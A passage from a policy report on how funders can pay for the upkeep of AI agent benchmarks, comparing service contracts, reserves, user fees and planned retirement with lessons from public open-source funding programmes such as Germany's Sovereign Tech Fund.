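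Relying on one donor is another risk. Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the general support that Epoch AI lists on its site. General support goes to organisations, so it does little to help a professor with one benchmark and two students. A funder could support an organisation that agrees to take over such benchmarks, as Arcadia Impact did before May 2026.

### Service contracts

A service contract pays for people to be available, and AISI's own staff used the collection and would notice if the service got worse. Even so, the contract for autumn 2025 covered only three months, and its value fell while the collection and the number of users were growing. It is hard to hire an experienced engineer with only three months' pay guaranteed. ARIA's contract for the Arena also needs renewal, but it starts with a full year.

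A buyer could avoid much of this with a two-year term and six months' notice of any cut. At £53,000 a quarter, that notice would have committed AISI to £106,000, much less than the cost of rebuilding the team. The contract could also set response times. If the buyer agrees to pay for replies within three days, and the records show that this takes 68 hours a week, both sides can see that a budget for 45 hours is too small.

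Under a contract, the buyer's needs also come first. AISI has more reason to pay for repairs to a hacking benchmark it runs before each major release than for repairs to one that only academics use. A foundation that wants the academic benchmark maintained could add money to the contract and specify which benchmarks that money covers.

### A reserve in the first grant

If a grant sets aside money for upkeep, the team doesn't have to apply for another one. ForecastBench's grant covers three years of maintenance. Most other benchmarks go out of date less visibly than a forecasting test, so it is easier to leave upkeep out of their budgets.

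The reserve is hard to set in advance because nobody knows how much upkeep the benchmark will need. A reserve of 10% of the sample budget, about $82,000, would pay for just over one year of the full programme of repairs, new tasks and model tests, or about 15 years of repairs alone at Inspect Evals' average cost. The funder should pay it in instalments that depend on the benchmark having users, so that no money goes to maintaining a benchmark nobody uses.

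Small reserves would go further if grantees pooled them. If grantees had set aside $16,200 from each of the 23 traced grants in the 2023 call, enough for three years of upkeep at Inspect Evals' average cost, the pool would have come to about $373,000, or 1.7% of the traced money. At Arcadia Impact's rates, that would have paid for the equivalent of about one full-time engineer for more than two years, which no single team could have done with its own share.

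### Payments from users

The people who run a benchmark are the first to notice its faults, and some of them could pay for its upkeep. Epoch AI sells the programs that check answers to its unsolved mathematics problems. It also does commissioned work, such as the FrontierMath audit, and aims to charge at least as much for it as industry consultants do. It spends any profit mainly on its public research.

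Public benchmarks are harder to charge for. AISI, CAISI, METR and RAND could have covered the full cost of Inspect Evals by paying £90,000 a year each, which is less than the cost of one full-time person. But Arcadia Impact reported contracts only with AISI. Each of the others could reasonably expect the service to continue without its money, at least until AISI reduced its share.

Charging for support while keeping the code free would avoid some of these problems. Arcadia Impact already tried to reserve some staff time for urgent requests from prominent users, and it could have sold a guaranteed reply within 24 hours. Government institutes and AI companies could probably afford this, and students could still download the benchmarks for free. But paying customers might get all the attention. A company that pays for repairs to a benchmark it reports scores on also has an interest in which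 faults the maintainers fix first, so the maintainers should publish every change and who paid for it.

### Planned retirement

A funder can also decide in advance when upkeep will end. The grant agreement could require the team to save a final version with its logs, mark the scores as final and stop adding tasks once two developers' models score above 95%. ARIA has a similar arrangement for the Arena, where it can retire old challenges every quarter. Without such a plan, the decision is left to whichever user is influential enough to make it, as OpenAI was when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified.

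Retiring a benchmark frees money for a successor, but some users may still need the old one. Inspect Evals still includes primary-school mathematics problems that leading models mastered long ago. Some organisations run its benchmarks to check that they have connected a new model properly. If a leading model gets only 60% on school arithmetic, the fault is almost certainly in the set-up. People who test small models also need easier tasks. A funder can therefore retire a benchmark in stages, starting by ending payment for new tasks and for tests of leading models. In the example of 40 office tasks, this would save $68,400 of the $73,800 a year and leave $5,400 for repairs.

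## What public funding of open-source software teaches

Open-source software, which anyone may use, change and pass on for free, had trouble with upkeep long before agent benchmarks did. Companies and governments build their systems on it, but few help to maintain it, and customers who do pay usually want new features rather than maintenance. *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship*, from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds such work, cites a 2024 survey of more than 500 maintainers in which one in three received no pay for the work and another 30% earned too little from it to live on.

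### Programmes that pay for software upkeep

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from the memory of web servers. OpenSSL is ready-made encryption code that programs across the web use, and it had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. The Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports open-source projects, responded by starting the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft pledged money. Some of it paid for two developers to work on OpenSSL full-time.

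Two American programmes support research software. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, supports established tools that biomedical researchers rely on. The National Science Foundation's Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems pays for an organisation to run a project, but not for writing the software.

Germany buys open-source maintenance directly. Its economics ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, and since November 2024 the fund has been one programme of the Sovereign Tech Agency. Maintainers sign contracts under public procurement law and receive payment as they complete each agreed milestone. Contracts are worth up to €1 million, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website on public-sector software.

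The rules in the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Applications Open* favour code that other software is built on. The fund does not pay for prototypes or for applications aimed at ordinary users, such as messaging apps. Reviewers ask how widely other technology uses the project, which sectors of society rely on it, whether important work lacks money, and how the public would benefit. They also judge the work plan and the applicants' expertise. Supported code must have a free licence, and no other public body may be paying for the same work.

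The fund had €11.5 million to spend in 2023 and €17 million in 2024, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*. By its second anniversary, it had received nearly 500 applications for work worth over €114 million but had invested more than €23 million in 60 technologies, according to Shiah's *Celebrating two years of empowering public digital infrastructure*. A parliamentary committee decided to add almost €3.4 million to the €15 million planned for 2025, according to heise online's *Budget 2025*. But parliament did not pass a budget before that year's election, and the agency warned applicants that decisions could take several months longer.

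The European Union has mostly paid for new projects. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) reports that its Next Generation Internet programme has spent about €190 million on more than 1,700 projects since 2018, an average of about €110,000 each.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Terms | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative, 2014 | Widely used projects that the initiative selected | Companies pledged $100,000 a year each for three years | Developers' time and security work |
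| Essential Open Source Software for Science, 2019 | Established tools for biomedical research | $50,000 to $250,000 for one year in the first round | Maintenance, development, documentation and community work |
| Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems, 2022 | Teams with an existing open-source product | Up to $300,000 for a year of planning, then up to $1.5 million over two years | An organisation to manage the project |
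| Sovereign Tech Fund, 2022 | Maintainers of basic software anywhere in the world | At least €50,000, for six months to two years | Agreed maintenance, security and development work |
| Next Generation Internet, 2018 | Small businesses and developers | About €110,000 per project on average | New open internet technology |

In its June 2026 strategy, the European Commission acknowledged that the €800 million it had allocated to open source in the current long-term budget lacked a strategic focus on sustaining projects. It proposed an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to pay for the upkeep and security of essential components. The instrument would get only part of the €2 billion that the EU hopes to mobilise for the whole strategy over seven years, according to *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) by the Free Software Foundation Europe, a campaign group.

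OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) asks for at least €350 million over the same period for a European version of the German fund. The figure comes from a feasibility study by Gates, Nummelin Carlberg and colleagues, which the software company GitHub helped fund. The Open Source Initiative thinks the maintenance instrument and a planned competitiveness fund could together serve the same purpose. The German agency is already running a pilot with EU money. But speakers at a Brussels conference in November 2026 said that long-term maintenance mechanisms still had to be built, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons Policy Summit 2026* (2026).

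### What changes when maintainers get paid

Small donations seem to have small effects. GitHub has let users send money to open-source developers through GitHub Sponsors since 2019. In the survey for *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), about half of the sponsored maintainers said the money motivated them fully or a great deal, but only 20.7% were satisfied with the amount. Development activity rose slightly in the short term, and discussion did not change. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) counted 49,148 users who could receive sponsorship in March 2026, more than three times as many as in June 2022. It described the effects on software development as understudied.

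*GitHub Sponsors* (2022) found that sponsored developers were more active than those who sought sponsors without success. But their activity may have attracted the sponsors, so comparing the two groups is not enough to measure the effect of sponsorship.

In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026), a data scientist at the agency, tried to solve this problem for the much larger German contracts. The study compared 12 code repositories from four of the fund's earliest projects with 62 unfunded repositories that had similar popularity and numbers of programs depending on them. The four projects were curl (the data-transfer tool that later closed its bug bounty), the Python Package Index, RubyGems and a set of tools for the Fortran language. Domenech Burin used a statistical model to extract common trends from the unfunded repositories' quarterly activity since 2015, fitted those trends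 to each funded repository's history before its contract, and projected that history forward. The estimated effect of the funding is the difference between the projected and actual activity.

The percentages below are converted from the paper's log-scale estimates. The p-value is the probability of estimating an effect at least this large if the funding did nothing.

| Measure | Estimated effect | p-value |
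|---|---|---|
| Changes saved to the code | +144% | 0.006 |
| Changes proposed for review | +138% | 0.038 |
| Proposed changes accepted | +176% | 0.040 |
| New fault reports and requests | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Fault reports and requests closed | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

Domenech Burin concludes that funding got more work out of the existing developers but did not attract new ones. Closed reports may well have doubled, but the projects varied too much to rule out chance. Releases may have fallen by almost half, though the model fitted the release history poorly even before the funding began. The average across the four projects also combines the effects of different kinds of work, since the curl contract was for fixing 122 known bugs and the Python contract was mainly for new features.

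Domenech Burin says the estimates are a guide to the direction of the effect rather than its size, because they cover four of the fund's 187 projects and vary widely. Projects that the fund shortlisted but could not afford would be a fairer comparison group, but Domenech Burin could not use them because the applicants had not agreed to let researchers use their data. A benchmark funder that wants to compare its grantees with narrowly rejected applicants should therefore ask for this consent on the application form.

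Code changes are also a poor measure of the work's value. For the Sovereign Tech Fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023), interviewers from outside the programme team spoke to people from six of the nine pilot projects, which had six-month contracts of about €200,000. Most projects had used the money to speed up urgent work that they would otherwise have fitted around paid support contracts. Companies had typically paid them for specific functions, whereas the fund's money let them improve the internal structure of the software. One project set up a round-the-clock emergency rota. The six projects that agreed to an interview may have been happier with the funding than the three that did not, but the people interviewed could explain what the extra activity was for.

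### Whether projects outlive the money

The European Commission cites a study by the consultancy Gartner in which 74% of Next Generation Internet projects continued after their first funding, and 32% obtained renewed or additional funding. At least 42% of projects therefore continued without further funding. The Commission does not say how long the projects lasted, and a project can continue with much less work than before.

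In *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025), Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues followed 18,247 scientific software projects and counted a project as abandoned if nobody had changed its code in the last six months of the data. Over a 15-year window, the average project stayed active for 6.4 years. Code written for a single publication lasted 3.9 years, and infrastructure that several fields share lasted 7.4.

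They then estimated how each characteristic changes the risk of abandonment when the others are equal:

| Characteristic | Risk of abandonment at any given time |
|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure, compared with code for one publication | 45% lower |
| Government staff among the main authors | 14% lower |
| Description mentions a funder or a publication | 10% lower |
| University staff among the main authors | 8% higher |

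Agent benchmarks often begin as code that academics write for one paper, which places them in the study's shorter-lived groups. The study cannot show that funding keeps projects alive, because durable projects may find funders more easily, and the researchers did not separate mentions of money from mentions of papers. They also left out repositories with little activity, so ordinary research code probably has a shorter life than their averages suggest.

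Even so, 3.9 years is more than twice as long as Cybench, the hacking benchmark, took to reach saturation. A team can keep a benchmark's code active for years after the leading models have solved every task, so a benchmark needs more than funding that keeps the project going.

### Paying people as well as projects

In 2025 the German agency began a fellowship that paid six maintainers directly. In *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*, one of them, hugovk, describes spending the time on getting new versions of Python released smoothly, training newcomers and supporting the wider community. Such work would be hard to write into a contract as a list of milestones.

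Benchmarks need similar work, especially training a successor before the person who built an environment leaves. By Arcadia Impact's 2025 figures for maintaining Inspect Evals, a full-time maintainer cost £120,000 a year and could look after about 30 benchmarks. A half-time fellowship of £60,000 a year would therefore cover about 15, and could go to a graduating student who had built one of them and was willing to learn the others.

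Pay would be a bigger obstacle for a benchmark fellowship than it was in Germany. None of the pilot projects could charge its usual commercial rate, and some people accepted 30% less because they cared about the software. AI developers pay high prices for training tasks and for people who can build them, so a fellowship that paid below market rates might attract few good applicants. Funding one well-paid fellow who trains a successor is probably better than funding two poorly paid ones who leave within months.

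### Buying maintenance as a service

The German fund employs programme managers who understand open-source development and work out each contract with the maintainers. Their expertise makes up for the fact that the fund does not maintain curl or RubyGems itself, much as a foundation may pay for benchmarks without running them. The pilot projects valued this expertise, and some interviewees contrasted it with customers who needed the work explained to them. A benchmark funder could hire one such manager for its whole portfolio.

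The German procedure would be too slow for benchmarks, however. The first review takes up to ten weeks, agreeing on the work with a programme manager and outside experts up to eight, and legal checks and the contract up to eight more. The total of up to six months is about a third of the time for which Cybench and CVE-Bench could be used to tell the best models apart. The funder could instead sign a standing contract with a maintenance team before anything breaks and give it a list of benchmarks to look after.

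Contracts also have to be large enough to justify the paperwork. The fund originally set its minimum at €150,000 but later cut it to €50,000 because some maintainers could not take on the equivalent of a full-time job (Krakenbürger, *Submit your proposals*). Even €50,000 would pay for more than nine years of repairs to a single benchmark at the average cost for Inspect Evals, so it would better suit a group of nine or ten benchmarks.

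Researchers have asked for smaller and steadier support than any of these contracts provide. *Future Directions of the Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation (CSSI) Program* (2020) collects views on a National Science Foundation programme for scientific software. One respondent wanted just enough funding after the main development to cover regular maintenance. Another thought a second round of funding was justified if people had begun to use the software. The same test would work for benchmarks, but a funder would have to apply it within months of release, while the scores are still informative.

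### Finding what others depend on

Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) lists five tasks that the feasibility study proposed for a European fund. The first is to identify the most critical dependencies, meaning software that other programs need in order to work. The Commission plans to work with the EU's cybersecurity agency to list the most exposed dependencies, and to judge its maintenance instrument partly by the share of them that receive support.

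Download counts can understate how widely software is used. A phone maker may download curl once and install it on millions of phones, and maintainers usually cannot track use after that. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency therefore also surveys developers. Its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, open until 30 November 2026, invited developers anywhere to name up to three projects that matter to them and describe the problems those projects face.

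Benchmark use is often easier to trace, because developers and governments publish scores. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* has counted the evaluations in developers' system cards. A funder could update that count every few months, add government test reports and safety policies, and see which benchmarks people rely on for decisions. The funder would still need a survey to find private use, since government testers do not name every test they run.

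The count should include the parts that benchmarks share. The security test *RedTeamCUA*, for example, would stop working if nobody repaired the older environments it borrows. Repairing a shared component can keep dozens of tests running, and the component remains useful as models improve.

The German criteria also include whether important work lacks money. A popular benchmark may need no help if a company already maintains it, while a test of biological risks that three governments use may have no maintainer. The criteria do not cover how much longer a project will be informative, because a software fund does not need to ask that. Cybench was well known by April 2026 but already saturated, which made it a poor candidate for new tasks.

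### Paying for governance

Open-source projects need someone to hold money, sign contracts and settle disagreements. In the German pilot, five of the nine contracts went to an organisation that handled finances for developers elsewhere, and some projects asked for help setting up their own legal body. The National Science Foundation's programme exists to meet this need, and the Commission plans a set of guides for people starting foundations in Europe.

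Governance also includes deciding whom to trust. In 2024 a developer found a deliberate security hole in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The person who planted it had contributed useful work for about two years and had become a maintainer alongside an overstretched volunteer. A benchmark with private tasks and an exhausted maintainer faces a similar risk that is harder to notice. A helpful newcomer might pass the answers to an AI developer, and outsiders would see only an unexpected rise in a score.

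A benchmark needs rules on who may see private tasks, who decides that a task is faulty, and when a correction makes old scores invalid. The dispute over FrontierMath arose partly because contributors didn't know who had access. These rules take time to write but cost little afterwards, and one host organisation could apply them to many benchmarks. The host would need income from several sources, because users would have reason to doubt it if it depended on money from one of the companies whose models it tests.

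Public money does not remove such doubts. In *Organizing Public Support for Open Digital Infrastructure*, Lührsen, Heimstädt and Gegenhuber (2025) describe the potential of government involvement in decentralised communities and the tensions it creates, and see a role for intermediaries like the German agency. The tension could be sharper with benchmarks, since a government that tests models may want to keep some tasks secret that the builders want to publish.

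### Where benchmarks differ from libraries

A library can be as useful in ten years as it is today if someone keeps it compatible with the software around it. More users generally help, because they report faults, and Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that projects lasted longer when more software depended on them. But more users of a benchmark mean more copies of its tasks in circulation, and even a perfectly maintained benchmark becomes less informative as models improve.

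This changes what upkeep costs. Suppose a benchmark starts the year with 20 tasks that still separate the best models, and half stop doing so within a year because models solve them or have seen the answers. The team has to write ten new tasks a year to stay at 20. At the $7,400 per task in the sample budget for office tasks, that costs $74,000 a year, nearly 14 times the $5,400 for repairs. The real cost is likely to be higher, because the new tasks will usually have to be harder than the old ones. A funder that copied the software programmes and paid only for repairs would keep the benchmark running, but it would stop being useful.

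Some rules used in software funding would block work that benchmarks need. The German fund does not finance prototypes, which could exclude a successor benchmark. It also requires a free licence for everything it supports, which rules out private tasks. A funder could avoid the licence problem by paying for the environment and grader under an open licence and buying the private tasks under a separate contract.

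Copying an abandoned project also works less well for benchmarks than for other software. The Commission wants its maintenance instrument to give Europe the capacity to "fork" projects, which means copying the code and developing it separately. If a library's maintainers give up, a new team can fork it and most users will hardly notice. A new team can fork a benchmark's public parts, but it won't have the private tasks unless the original builders hand them over.

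Continued activity is a reasonable sign of success for software, but a benchmark can stay active for too long. For some benchmarks, the remaining money is best spent on retiring them properly.

Software funders have begun to plan for the end of projects. In January 2026 the German agency and Software Heritage (2026), an archive of source code, agreed to preserve every project that the fund supports. A benchmark archive would also need to keep private tasks sealed for as long as anyone uses them to test models. Tasks that teach hacking or weapons skills might have to stay sealed permanently.

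Software developers also retire old versions on a schedule. Python's developers release a new version every year, support each one for about five years and announce the end date in advance, so users have time to switch. A benchmark team could publish and retire numbered editions in the same way. Before retiring an edition, it would run several models on both that edition and its replacement, so that readers could relate the two sets of scores.
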